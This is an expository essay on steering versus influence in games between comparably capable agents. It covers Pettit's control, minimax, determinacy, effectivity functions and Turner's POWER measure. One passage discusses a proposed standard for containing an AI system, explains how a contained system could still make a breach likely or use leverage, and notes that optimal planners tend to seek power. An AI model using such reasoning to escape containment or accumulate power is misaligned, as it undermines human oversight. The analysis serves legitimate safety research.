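# Steering and influence when comparably capable agents want different things

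## What it means to steer an outcome, and what it means only to influence it

When several agents, such as people, firms, states or computer programs, share an environment and want different things from it, the outcome usually depends on all of them. An agent has *influence* over an outcome if what she does affects it. She *steers* the outcome if she can bring it to a target of her own, and could have brought it to a range of other targets, despite what the other agents do. The distinction matters most when the agents are about equally able, because then nearly all of them have some influence and it can be hard to find one who decides the result. Political philosophers, voting theorists, game theorists (who study mathematically how people choose when the results depend on others' choices) and researchers who build programs that learn alongside one another have each worked on parts of the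 problem.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit (2015), in *Three Mistakes about Democracy*, treats control as influence that imposes a direction, and illustrates the difference with a busy road junction. Someone with no authority steps into the road and gives hand signals like a police officer, inviting drivers to ignore the lights. Some drivers follow her signals, some try to slip past, and others honk. She makes a great difference to the traffic, and probably reduces it to chaos, whereas a police officer making the same gestures would control it. On Pettit's account, the officer has a range of signals to choose from, each signal reliably produces its own effect, and the resulting pattern is one the officer seeks. The impostor has the same range of signals, but the cars' movements are more or less random in relation to them.

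Pettit uses the distinction in an argument about democracy. The economist Joseph Schumpeter held that elections give the people only a wayward kind of influence over their leaders. Pettit answers that the weather could have that kind of influence too, and that a real democracy has to give its people control. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, argues that Pettit's model of democracy gives them less than that.

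The officer and the impostor make the same gestures at the junction, so we couldn't tell which one is in charge from a list of the movements each can make. The difference between them must lie in the drivers. Most of what we call the officer's control is other people's readiness to respond in a certain way.

Control need not involve much visible action either. Pettit also describes a cowboy who rides behind his cattle and does nothing while they keep to the track, but would step in if one strayed. Because he would step in, he controls the herd even on days when he makes no visible difference to it. His control is coarser than the officer's, since it rules out many places the herd might go but leaves its exact path open. Pettit thinks a people controls its government mostly in this way, by making many policies unthinkable.

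Daniel Dennett's book on free will, *Elbow Room* (1984), says that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. Control therefore requires a range of possible targets. Pettit denies that the impostor controls the traffic on the assumption that she wanted the cars to obey her. If she had wanted chaos, she would have got what she wanted, but by Dennett's definition she still would not control the traffic, because chaos is the only state she can drive it into.

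Some definitions lead to a different conclusion. In *Control*, Kearns argues that an agent controls a state of affairs to the degree that her wanting it makes it probable and causes it without a freak chain of events. By that measure, a lover of chaos controls the chaos rather well. But Kearns also grades an agent's control over objects by its effectiveness (how reliably she produces what she intends), its fineness, and its extent (how many states of affairs she controls). The impostor is effective at one thing, but her control has almost no fineness or extent. Steering, as used here, requires some of all three.

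The *Elbow Room* definition fits a radio-controlled aeroplane and its pilot very well, but it fits less well when B is an agent who is also trying to control A. Suppose that both care about the temperature of one room. A has a plan that brings it to 90°F whatever B does, and B has a plan that brings it to 60°F whatever A does. If both carried out their plans, the room would have to be at 90°F and 60°F at once, so at most one of them can have such a plan, and possibly neither does. This is true however clever they are. Each could still control something different, or both could influence the temperature.

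An aeroplane also responds to the stick in the same way whether or not the pilot means well, whereas B can work out what A is after, refuse, bluff, or respond differently next time. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, describes free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, and holds that an agent who wants to keep it has to protect the privacy of her thinking from those who would turn her into a puppet. If A can predict B's every response, A has a means of controlling B. The degrees of control that Kearns defines become unstable for a related reason. A tightrope walker who means to cross makes it probable that he will, and that probability is definite as long as nobody at the far end shakes the rope. If an opponent is standing there, the probability depends on what she decides to do.

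Writers on power distinguish *power to*, an agent's ability to bring something about, from *power over*, her ability to change what another agent does. A castaway may have the power to build a hut but power over nobody. De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, collects definitions of power over. The most famous is the political scientist Robert Dahl's, from 1957: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. By that definition, the impostor at the junction has power over every driver who brakes or honks. De Luca objects that definitions of this sort leave out the direction of the change. The economist Samuel Bowles specifies a direction. For him, it is enough for power over B that A can use or threaten sanctions to move B's actions in ways that further A's interests, while B cannot do this to A. If each of two agents can do this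 to the other, neither meets the condition, and we still do not know whose interests the outcome will serve.

### The vocabulary of games

Game theory has precise language for such situations, which a small example can introduce. Two suspects, Ada and Ben, sit in separate rooms, and each must either stay silent or confess. This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the numbers De Luca uses. Ada's number comes first in each box, and −6 can be read as six years in prison.

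| | Ben stays silent | Ben confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada stays silent** | −1, −1 | −6, 0 |
| **Ada confesses** | 0, −6 | −5, −5 |

The *game form* consists of the agents, the actions open to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions (here, the sentences the two suspects would serve). It leaves out the agents' preferences, which are represented by the *payoffs*, numbers that express how good each outcome is for each agent. In the table, each suspect cares only about their own sentence. If Ben cared more about Ada's freedom than about his own, the payoffs would change within the same game form. The game form is useful for identifying steering because an agent who steers an outcome could also have brought about others. To test whether an agent can do this, we keep the game form fixed and vary the agent's goal.

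A *strategy* is a plan for what a player does in every situation she may face. Ada has only two, to stay silent or to confess, because she chooses once without knowing Ben's answer. If Ben could hear her answer before he gave his own, he would have four: always stay silent, always confess, do what she did, or do the opposite. A player with a *mixed strategy* chooses among such plans by chance. Ada might roll a die and confess on a six, so even someone who knew her plan could not be sure of her answer.

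A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only her own. Both confessing is an equilibrium, because Ada would go from five years to six by switching to silence, and so would Ben. If both stay silent, either could gain by confessing and going free, so that is not an equilibrium. The two boxes where only one confesses are not equilibria either, because the silent suspect would save a year by confessing. Both confessing is therefore the only equilibrium, although both suspects would prefer the box where both are silent.

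They can agree on that because their combined payoff varies with the outcome. The totals are −2, −6, −6 and −10. In a *constant-sum game*, the total is the same in every outcome, so one side's gain is the other's loss. This would be a constant-sum game if the court always handed out ten years in total and their answers affected only the split. Every box would then add up to −10, and they would have nothing to agree about. A constant-sum game whose total is zero is *zero-sum*.

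De Luca also uses the table to measure how much hold one player would need over the other's aims. Suppose that Ada gives some weight $c$ to Ben's payoff and the remaining weight, $1-c$, to her own. When Ben confesses, confessing is worth −5 to her whatever the weight, because both get five years. Silence is worth $-6(1-c)$, since she gets six years and he gets none. She therefore goes on confessing as long as

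$$-5 \geq -6(1-c), \quad \text{that is,} \quad c \leq \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

The threshold is the same when Ben stays silent. So if Ben could get Ada to care about his sentence just over a fifth as much as her own, while he stayed as selfish as before, she would stay silent and he would confess and go free. Ben would be exercising directed power over Ada by changing her aims, while the actions open to both suspects stayed the same.

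### Guarantee, influence and response

Three questions help distinguish steering from influence. What can one agent guarantee, whatever the others do? How much does the outcome change if she acts differently and the others do not? Does the outcome still follow her goal once the others respond?

An agent *can force* a set of outcomes if one of her strategies keeps the outcome in that set whatever the others do. Ada picks the row and Ben picks the column, so she can force either row but never a single box. If she confesses, she gets at most five years, but if she stays silent, she could get six. Her *security level*, the highest payoff she can guarantee herself, is therefore −5.

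She has considerable influence, but mostly over Ben's sentence. If his answer stays fixed, changing hers shifts her own sentence by one year and his by five. The same is true of him, so each suspect's time in prison depends mostly on the other's answer.

Ada would most like to go free, which requires her to confess while Ben stays silent. But if she confesses, Ben does better to confess too, and she serves five years. If she aims instead for both of them to stay silent, she has to stay silent herself, and Ben, following his own interests, confesses and leaves her with six. She can secure neither her freedom nor mutual silence, although her choice always affects how many years she serves.

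An agent's measured influence can depend on what we hold fixed. In a post on control, the pseudonymous writer tsvibt (2022) describes a house where the thermostat is set to 90°F and someone switches on a window air conditioner. The room still gets hot, but the more powerful the air conditioner, the harder the furnace has to work. In tsvibt's terms, the air conditioner has very little "optimization power" over the temperature, because it can barely change it, but its "control amplitude" is not negligible. If we fix the rate at which the furnace burns fuel, the air conditioner may cool the room by several degrees. If we instead fix the thermostat's setting, which amounts to the furnace's strategy, the temperature hardly moves. When the other side's moves are responses to the agent's, holding those moves fixed can make the agent's influence look large even though the other side would cancel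 it.

The opposite error is to conclude from low measured influence that an agent cannot steer. While the cattle keep to the track, the cowboy can ride a little closer or hang back without moving the herd. His measured influence on such a day is close to zero, yet he can guarantee that the herd stays within bounds. The air conditioner cannot guarantee that for the temperature.

### What "comparably capable" can mean

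Agents have equal *actions* when the same moves are open to each, as they are to Ada and Ben. The impostor and the police officer also have equal actions, but their actions may have very different effects when other people respond to the two differently. Agents can also have equal actions without having equal *information*. If Ben hears Ada's answer before giving his own, both can still only confess or stay silent, but he knows something she does not.

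Equal *foresight* means the agents plan equally far ahead and understand one another equally well. Two chess players both see the whole board and have the same pieces, but the one who calculates six moves ahead will usually beat the one who calculates two. *Resources* can differ even when everything else is equal. Two shareholders may both be able to vote yes or no, know the same facts and reason equally well, but if one holds sixty percent of the shares and a simple majority decides, the other's vote never changes the result.

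So whether one of two equals steered the other depends heavily on the respects in which they were equal. A voting rule can give every member the same ballot while some members know far more than others about how the rest will vote. Two players of a repeated game can have the same moves available when only one has noticed that her opponent adapts to what she does. Even agents that are equal in every respect don't necessarily share the steering. Suppose the air conditioner has its own thermostat, set to 60°F, and can remove heat as fast as the furnace supplies it. Both machines then run at full power, and the room drifts towards the outdoor temperature.

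## Two agents with opposite aims for one outcome

In the game of matching pennies, Ada and Ben each hide a penny under a hand, heads or tails up, and then uncover them at the same time. Ada wins Ben's penny if the coins match, and Ben wins hers if they don't. The game is zero-sum, both players have the same two actions, and neither knows anything the other doesn't.

| | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails |
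|---|---|---|
| **Ada shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Ada shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Each player has as much influence on the result as anyone could have, because turning over one coin while the other stays put always reverses it. To say what either can guarantee, we need some notation. Let $a$ stand for a strategy of Ada's, $b$ for a strategy of Ben's, and $o(a,b)$ for the outcome when they play these against each other. Let $X$ be a set of outcomes, such as those in which the coins match. Ada *can force* $X$ if

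$$\exists a\ \forall b:\ o(a,b)\in X,$$

that is, if there is a strategy $a$ such that for every $b$ the outcome lies in $X$. She *cannot be kept from* $X$ if

$$\forall b\ \exists a:\ o(a,b)\in X,$$

that is, if for every $b$ there is some $a$ that puts the outcome in $X$. Game theorists call these conditions alpha-effectivity and beta-effectivity. They differ only in the order of the two phrases. To force a match, Ada has to name one strategy that works against everything Ben might do, whereas the weaker condition lets her fit her strategy to his. If she can force $X$, she cannot be kept from it either, since the same strategy will do as her reply every time.

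Matching pennies shows that the converse fails. Ada can't force a match, because Ben may show the opposite face, and she can't force a mismatch, because he may show the same one. But whichever face Ben shows, one face of her coin matches it and the other doesn't, so Ben can't keep her from either result. The same is true of Ben.

Ada can be kept from $X$ exactly when Ben can force the outcome out of $X$, meaning he has a strategy that leaves the outcome outside $X$ whatever she does.

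Two people with thermostats cannot both have a plan that sets one room to the temperature they want, and the general proof of this takes two lines:

1. Suppose that $a$ forces $X$ and $b$ forces $Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ have no outcome in common.
2. Then $o(a,b)$ lies in $X$ because Ada plays $a$, and in $Y$ because Ben plays $b$, which is impossible.

In *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, Pauly (2001) calls this property regularity and treats it as a basic requirement of consistency. The proof assumes that Ada's playing $a$ never prevents Ben from playing $b$. In *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers*, Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) mention a case where that assumption fails, in which two people are in a room with one chair and either can sit but not both. If we counted each as able to sit, we would be saying that they can force incompatible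 outcomes. To apply the proof, we would first have to add a rule for what happens when both try to sit.

### Tossing the coin, and looking at it

Ada can do better than pick a face. Suppose she shows heads with probability $p$ and Ben, independently, shows heads with probability $q$. The chance of a match is

$$P = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

If Ada tosses her coin fairly, so that $p=\tfrac12$, the chance of a match is $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$, whatever $q$ is. Ben can show heads every time, alternate, or study Ada's habits, but none of these changes that chance. He can also fix it at one half by tossing his own coin fairly.

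One half is also the only chance of a match that Ada can guarantee. If she shows heads 60 percent of the time, Ben can always show tails, and the coins will match 40 percent of the time. In general, if she shows heads with probability $p$, he can make the chance of a match as low as the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, or as high as the larger. Her position is similar to that of the lover of chaos at the road junction, who also has only one target available.

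Tossing also has a curious effect on influence. The formula for the chance of a match is the same as

$$P = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

When Ben tosses fairly, the last bracket is zero, so no change in Ada's habits affects the odds. She still has just as much influence on each single result, because turning over her coin would have reversed it. Whether we call her influential therefore depends on whether we mean in one play or on average over many.

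Now suppose Ben uncovers his coin first and Ada sees it before she chooses. She can force a match by copying Ben or a mismatch by showing the opposite face, so she can fully steer the result, and Ben can force neither outcome. Tossing his coin no longer helps him, because Ada responds to the face on the table. The two players still have the same coins and the same ability to reason, so Ada's advantage comes only from seeing Ben's coin before she chooses.

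If Ada sees Ben's move before choosing hers, her plan can contain a separate reply to each $b$. This turns "for every $b$ there is an $a$" into "there is a plan that works for every $b$", so she can force any outcome that Ben could not prevent when they chose at the same time. Partial information gives her partial steering. If she only glimpses Ben's coin, she might read it correctly 60 percent of the time, whichever face it shows. Copying what she thinks she saw then gives a 60 percent chance of a match, and showing the opposite gives 40 percent. By randomizing between the two, she can set the chance anywhere in between. Going first hurts Ben here, although in some other games a player gains from a visible commitment.

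### Von Neumann's theorem and Zermelo's

The fair toss is an instance of a general result. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (a paper on the theory of parlour games), proved what we now call the minimax theorem. It covers every two-player zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many strategies. Let $u(p,q)$ be Ada's average payoff when she uses the mixed strategy $p$ and Ben uses $q$. Then there is a number $v$, the *value* of the game, such that

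$$\max_p \min_q u(p,q) \;=\; \min_q \max_p u(p,q) \;=\; v.$$

The left side is the most that Ada can guarantee herself on average if Ben knows her mix and responds as well as he can. The right side is the least that Ben can hold her to on average if she knows his mix. The left side can never be larger than the right, since it can't hurt Ada to know more. Without mixing, the left side in matching pennies is −1 and the right side is 1, so Ada gains two pennies by choosing second instead of first. With mixing, both sides are 0.

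So each player can guarantee an average payoff at least as good for them as $v$, and neither can do better against good play by the other. The rules and the payoffs determine $v$, and the players cannot change it.

An older theorem comes from a 1913 paper on chess by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Its modern form covers any finite two-player game without chance in which the players take turns and see every move. In such a game, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. White can force a win if White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a next move, and so on, until White has won. If this is false, then for every move by White, Black has a reply such that, for every next move by White, and so on, White has not won at the end. Black can therefore avoid losing by making those replies. The same argument works with the colours exchanged, so if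 neither player can force a win, each can force at least a draw.

Zermelo mainly wanted to know how long a player in a winning position needs to force the win, according to Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*. He argued that it never takes more moves than there are positions in the game. The mathematician Dénes König objected that Zermelo had only considered an opponent who does the same thing whenever a position recurs. László Kalmár repaired the proof soon afterwards, and Schwalbe and Walker find a clear statement of what is now called Zermelo's theorem in Kalmár's paper. None of the three asked von Neumann's question of how a player should behave to get a good result.

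The theorem proves that one of three things is true of chess, but not which. A strategy may exist without anyone being able to find it. If White can force a win, two evenly matched players who don't know how will still each win some games and lose others, and it would be strange to say that White was steering all along. "Can force" describes the game form, and a player needs enough foresight to find and follow such a strategy.

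### Determined and undetermined game forms

Le Roux, Martin-Dorel and Smaus (2017), in *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle*, call a two-player game form *determined* if, however we divide its outcomes into wins for one player and wins for the other, one of them has a winning strategy. Equivalently, for every set $X$ of outcomes, either Ada can force the outcome into $X$ or Ben can force it out of $X$. This property doesn't depend on what the players want. Chess has it, but matching pennies doesn't, because neither player has a winning strategy. In the following game form, which is determined, Ada chooses the row and Ben the column.

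| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | X | Z |
| **Bottom** | Y | Y |

Ada can force Y by choosing the bottom row, or she can choose the top row and leave Ben to pick between X and Z. Ben's column matters only if she chooses the top row, so he can choose as if she had, and he loses nothing by not seeing her choice. In any determined form, an agent can force whatever the other agent cannot prevent, so seeing the other's move first does not let her guarantee anything more.

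A second example from Le Roux and colleagues is undetermined, although its players are far from equal:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | X | Y | Z |
| **Bottom** | Y | Z | X |

Ben can rule out any one outcome by choosing the column where it doesn't appear, but he cannot force one, because each column leaves two possibilities and Ada's choice of row determines which occurs. Ada cannot rule out any outcome. So if Ada wins with X or Y and Ben wins with Z, neither has a winning strategy.

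The theorem in that paper's title is that every determined game form with finitely many outcomes has a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, whatever the two players want, as long as their preferences don't run in circles. Two separate proof-checking programs have confirmed the proof. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium, because one of the players always wishes she had shown the other face.

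Whether a longer game is determined depends on its stages. In *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021) study games in which both players choose at once at every stage and their choices settle which stage comes next. If the form at every stage is determined, the whole game is determined for a very wide class of objectives. A single undetermined form is enough to build a game where neither player has a winning strategy. For these objectives, simultaneous choice can therefore leave both players without a winning strategy only if the game has stages where each player's best choice depends on a choice she can't see.

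### A struggle over the temperature

Agents often press against each other continuously instead of making one choice each. The following example is an invented illustration. A room is at 21°C. Ada wants it at 24 and Ben wants it at 18. Each has a machine that can push the temperature up or down, each can see what the other's machine is doing, and the two pushes simply add up. If $x$ is the temperature, and $u$ and $v$ are Ada's and Ben's pushes in degrees per hour, then

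$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u + v, \qquad -m_A \le u \le m_A, \qquad -m_B \le v \le m_B,$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are their maximum pushes.

If both maximums are 1.0, and Ada pushes up and Ben pushes down, both at full power, the room stays at 21. By pushing this hard, Ada can guarantee that it never falls below 21, and Ben can guarantee that it never rises above 21. Neither can guarantee more. If Ada switched her machine off for an hour, the room would cool by a degree, and she couldn't regain that degree as long as Ben kept pushing. But while both machines run at full power, someone who watched only the thermometer might conclude that they were off.

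If Ben's maximum falls to 0.9 degrees per hour, Ada's full push raises the temperature by at least 0.1 degrees per hour whatever he does. It therefore climbs the three degrees to 24 in at most 30 hours, and she can then hold it there by offsetting his actions. She could also have taken it to 26 or down to 18. Ada has full steering, and Ben can only delay her, even though he is nine-tenths as strong.

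The delay can be long, though. Against full resistance, Ada needs $3/(m_A-m_B)$ hours, which is 300 hours if the maximums are 1.0 and 0.99. If the struggle ends after a fixed time $T$, Ada can guarantee a temperature of at least $21+(m_A-m_B)T$, and Ben can guarantee that it is no higher. With maximums of 1.0 and 0.9 and a limit of ten hours, the room ends at 22 if both do their best, which neither of them wants. The two guarantees are equal, as in von Neumann's theorem, but here neither agent has to randomize, because a full push is each agent's best response to a full push by the other. Neither has to see the other's machine to secure that guarantee.

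Such a struggle is a simple *differential game*, in which two players continuously change the state of things and can adjust their choices from moment to moment. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed the theory at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Differential Games II*, Isaacs (1954) examined how to define such games. His 1965 book applied the theory to pursuit, firing and manoeuvre, and athletic contests, according to the publisher's description in the University of St Andrews' *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*.

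His best-known problem dates from 1951. As The Magnet's *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem* describes it, a driver tries to run over a pedestrian in an empty parking lot. The car is faster, but the pedestrian can turn more tightly and hopes to hold out until rescue comes. We could compare the strength of the agents setting the room's temperature with a single number, but here each agent has a different advantage. We can't tell which of them can force the outcome they want until we work through the chase for the particular speeds and turning circles.

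### What individuals and groups can force

With more than two agents, groups matter as well as individuals. An *effectivity function*, which Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg studied in a 1982 paper, lists for every group the sets of outcomes its members can force by acting together. In matching pennies, Ada's and Ben's individual lists each contain only the trivial set "match or mismatch". Their joint list also contains "match" and "mismatch" separately, because they can agree to show the same face or different ones.

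Pauly gives the conditions under which such lists could come from a real game form, at least when there are finitely many outcomes. No group can force an impossible outcome, and every group can force the outcome to be one of those available. A group that can force $X$ can also force any larger set that contains $X$. If two groups with no common members can force $X$ and $Y$ respectively, together they can force the outcome to lie in both. All the agents together can bring about anything that the rules haven't already excluded.

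Pauly shows that if everything the whole group can force can also be forced by some member acting alone, then the same member can force all of it. That member is a dictator, who can choose any outcome regardless of what the others do. In a group without a dictator, agents can therefore force some things only by cooperating.

A game can nevertheless have a dictator at every stage and none overall. Suppose Ada first either settles on Y or hands over to Ben, who then picks X or Z. At each stage, one person has complete control over what happens next, but Ada cannot force X and Ben cannot prevent Y. *Coalition logic* is a formal language for such situations. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, writes $[C]\varphi$ for "group $C$ can bring it about that $\varphi$". We can nest such statements, so $[\text{Ada}][\text{Ben}]X$ means that Ada can bring about a position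 from which Ben can bring about X. His earlier paper also distinguishes what a group can bring about eventually from what it can maintain throughout. In the room with equal machines, Ada can maintain a temperature of at least 21, but she cannot bring about 24 even in the long run.

An agent who cannot force an outcome may or may not be able to force its opposite. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, therefore asks whether she can force each one, which gives four possible combinations of answers.

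| | Can force it? | Can force the opposite? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full control** | Yes | Yes | Ada, on a match, when she sees Ben's coin first |
| **Positive determination** | Yes | No | One of several monitors, on an emergency shutdown that each can trigger |
| **Adverse determination** | No | Yes | A member of a board, on a motion that needs unanimous consent |
| **Full inability** | No | No | Ada, on a match, when the players choose together |

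If one side has full control over a question, the other side must have full inability, by the two-line proof. But one side's full inability doesn't imply that the other has full control. In ordinary matching pennies, both players have full inability and neither has full control. Wang shows that the reverse implication holds in game forms where one side can force whatever the other can't prevent. For two players, these are the determined game forms.

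Wang also proposes full inability as a standard for containing an AI system. The system should be unable to force a breach of its containment, and also unable to force the absence of a breach, since it could use that ability as leverage. The standard seems weaker than it sounds. Each player in matching pennies meets it, yet each can still reverse the result by turning over a coin. A contained system could likewise meet the standard and still make a breach very likely.

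Lists of what agents can force also don't show what they leave to others. Chen and colleagues give the example of two robots that send commands to a warehouse gate at the same moment. Robot A has the higher authority and can open the gate, close it, or delegate the decision to robot B, which can only signal "open" or "close". In one version delegation works, and in the other it is broken, so the gate closes whenever A delegates. Both versions have the same effectivity function. A can force the gate open and can force it closed, while B can force nothing. The trivial set "open or closed" is on A's list in both versions, because any agent that can force the gate open can also force it to be open or closed.

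The two versions differ in A's *actual powers*. A set of outcomes is an actual power of an agent if one of her actions guarantees an outcome in the set and still lets the others bring about any outcome in it. The set "open or closed" is an actual power of A only when delegation works, because delegating then leaves both outcomes to B, whereas each of A's actions leaves exactly one possible outcome when delegation is broken. B's actual powers are the same in both versions, so only A's show whether B can get to decide. For two agents, Chen and colleagues found conditions that are met by exactly those lists of actual powers that some game could produce. With three agents, the corresponding conditions are no longer sufficient, because the lists for overlapping groups must also be compatible with each other.

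### Preferences and odds

All these accounts describe what agents could do but not what they want. Pauly is explicit about this choice and says that predicting behaviour would also require preferences. Preferences affect the outcome in the game form where Ada can settle on Y or let Ben choose between X and Z. Suppose Ada likes Z best, then Y, then X. If Ben prefers Z to X, she can let him choose and get Z, although she could not have forced it. If he prefers X to Z, she does better to settle on Y. Her powers are the same in both cases, but she can get Z only if Ben prefers it to X. Matching pennies would change even more if Ben also wanted a match. Both players would still have full inability, but they could both get what they wanted if one told the other beforehand which side they would play.

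The accounts also leave out likelihood. Suppose Ben secretly writes down a number from 1 to 100, and Ada wins if she names a different one. She can't force a win, since any number she names might be his, and she can't force a loss. She therefore has full inability, as in matching pennies. But if she names a number at random, she wins 99 times in 100 whatever Ben does. We need a measure that takes averages, such as POWER, to distinguish the two games.

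A player who randomizes can sometimes win with probability one even when no deterministic strategy guarantees a win. In one game that Bordais and colleagues discuss, the players in effect repeat matching pennies until the coins first fail to match, and the player who wants a mismatch wins if that ever happens. No fixed sequence of faces guarantees a mismatch, because the other player might show the same sequence forever. But if the player who wants a mismatch tosses a fair coin each round, the chance that none has occurred after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024, and it halves with every further round, approaching zero.

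## Measuring each player's power in a constant-sum game

*POWER*, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is one measure that takes averages, unlike lists of what agents can force. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner and his co-authors first defined it for a single agent.

Suppose Ada is about to order a drink, and we don't yet know whether she will want tea, coffee or juice. Each is equally likely, and she gets a payoff of 1 if she gets the drink she wants and 0 otherwise. At a café that serves all three, she always gets 1. At a café that serves only tea and coffee, she gets 1 two times in three, so her average is $\tfrac23$. These averages are her POWER at the two cafés. In general, if $A$ is the set of actions open to an agent and $D$ is a probability distribution over the payoff functions $r$ she might have, then

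$$\text{POWER} = \mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\Big[\max_{a\in A} r(a)\Big].$$

We measure an agent's POWER by drawing goals, finding the best action for each, and averaging the results. Because the goals vary, a high score means that the agent can reach many different targets, which steering also requires. Turner and his co-authors used the measure to argue that agents that plan optimally tend to choose actions that give them more POWER.

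### Adding other players

In the café example, nobody is working against Ada. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021) extends the measure to games with several players. midco is Jacob Stavrianos, who wrote the post, and TurnTrout is Turner, who supervised the project. In the post's example, a team is preparing a piece of work, and each member has her own goal for the result. Your POWER is highest if your teammates do exactly what you would like and lowest if they constantly sabotage you. A definition of your POWER therefore has to specify what the others are doing.

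Each player $i$ first learns her own goal $t_i$, which comes from a joint distribution that everyone knows. Then all the players choose their actions at once. A strategy $\sigma_i$ says what player $i$ does for each goal she might have, possibly by chance. We write $\sigma$ for the whole combination of strategies and $\sigma_{-i}$ for everyone's except player $i$'s. Let $f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})$ be her average payoff if her goal is $t_i$, she takes the action $a_i$, and the others follow their strategies. Her POWER is

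$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big].$$

Her own strategy does not appear on the right-hand side, because POWER measures how well she could do, whatever she is actually doing.

Turner explained in the comments on the post why the formula holds the others' strategies fixed. He had first thought of power as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts, which would be close to a security level averaged over goals, but he decided that this wasn't quite right. When there is only one agent, what she can achieve depends on the state of the world, and in a one-shot game the other players' strategies make up that state. So POWER resembles the condition that an agent "cannot be kept from" an outcome, since she fits her reply to what the others do. However, she knows only their strategies, so if Ben tosses his penny, she knows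 that he is tossing it but not how it lands.

### The theorem

Turner's first guess was that the players' POWER in a constant-sum game would always add up to the constant. Stavrianos formulated a theorem that contradicts this. Suppose the payoffs add up to $c$ for every combination of goals and actions. Then, for any combination of strategies $\sigma$,

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma)\;\ge\; c,$$

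and the two sides are equal exactly when $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium. The proof has four steps:

1. Take one player with one goal. Her best action earns at least as much as her actual strategy, because the largest of several numbers is at least as large as any average of them: $\max_{a_i} f_i \ge \mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\sigma_i(t_i)} f_i$.
2. Average both sides over her possible goals. The left side becomes $\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)$, and the right side becomes her expected payoff, $U_i(\sigma)$.
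3. Add up these inequalities for all the players. The expected payoffs on the right total $c$, because the actual payoffs always do.
4. The sums are equal only if the two sides in step 1 are equal for every player and every goal she might have. Each player is then already making a best response to the others, which is what defines a Nash equilibrium.

The assumption about payoffs is restrictive because it prevents the players' goals from varying independently. If Ada might want the coins either to match or to differ, Ben has to want the opposite in each case.

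The proof also gives the size of the excess. The difference between a player's POWER and her expected payoff is what she loses by not making her best reply, so total POWER equals $c$ plus the sum of these losses.

We can check this on matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Each player has a single goal, so there is nothing to average over. If Ada shows heads with probability $p$ and Ben with probability $q$, her average payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ and his is the negative of that. Ada could raise her average payoff to at most $|2q-1|$ by always showing the face Ben is more likely to show, so that is her POWER. Ben's is $|2p-1|$.

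| Ada shows heads | Ben shows heads | Ada's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| always | half the time | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% of the time | 60% of the time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| half the time | half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both always show heads, Ada wins every round, and her POWER is the 1 she already gets. Ben loses every round but could win every round by switching to tails, so his POWER is also 1. Both can have a POWER of 1 because each player's POWER is calculated with the other's strategy held fixed. The two POWERs sum to 2, which is the amount Ben could gain by switching from −1 to 1. If both toss fairly, neither can gain by changing strategy, and the sum is zero.

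In a chess game between two beginners, each player has the POWER to win, because perfect play would beat either of them. To simplify the example, midco and TurnTrout count draws as wins for Black. Zermelo's theorem then implies that one side can force a win, so if both players were perfect, only that side would have the POWER to win.

### How much of it is the other player's mistakes

When two players have one fixed goal each, a player's POWER can't fall below her security level, because she can do at least as well when she knows her opponent's strategy as when she doesn't. Any POWER Ada has above that level comes from Ben's mistakes. In matching pennies, her security level is zero, so all of her POWER comes from his mistakes, and Ben can remove it by tossing his coin. In the game where Ada has to avoid Ben's secret number, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, she can guarantee an average of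 0.98, so her POWER is at least that high however well Ben plays.

So a measurement of what one player could do to another may mostly reflect how badly the other is playing. midco and TurnTrout expect POWER to become scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. They use the term *power-scarcity* for the idea that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. In a constant-sum game, this must hold for any move from one equilibrium to another, because total POWER is the same at both.

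Away from equilibrium, total POWER can increase when one player plays better. Suppose Ben shows heads 60 percent of the time and Ada chooses by tossing a fair coin. Her POWER is 0.2, his is zero, and both earn zero on average. Ada then notices Ben's habit and starts showing heads every time. Her average payoff rises to 0.2, but Ben's POWER rises from zero to 1, because he could now beat her every time by showing tails. Total POWER therefore goes from 0.2 to 1.2. The theorem identifies where total POWER is lowest, but it does not imply that each improvement in play brings the players closer to that point.

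In games that are not constant-sum, power-scarcity is a conjecture, and the prisoner's dilemma seems to count against a strong version of it. If both suspects confess, each has a POWER of −5. If both stay silent, each could go free by confessing, so each has a POWER of 0. Moving from confession to silence therefore increases both suspects' POWER, with neither gaining at the other's expense.

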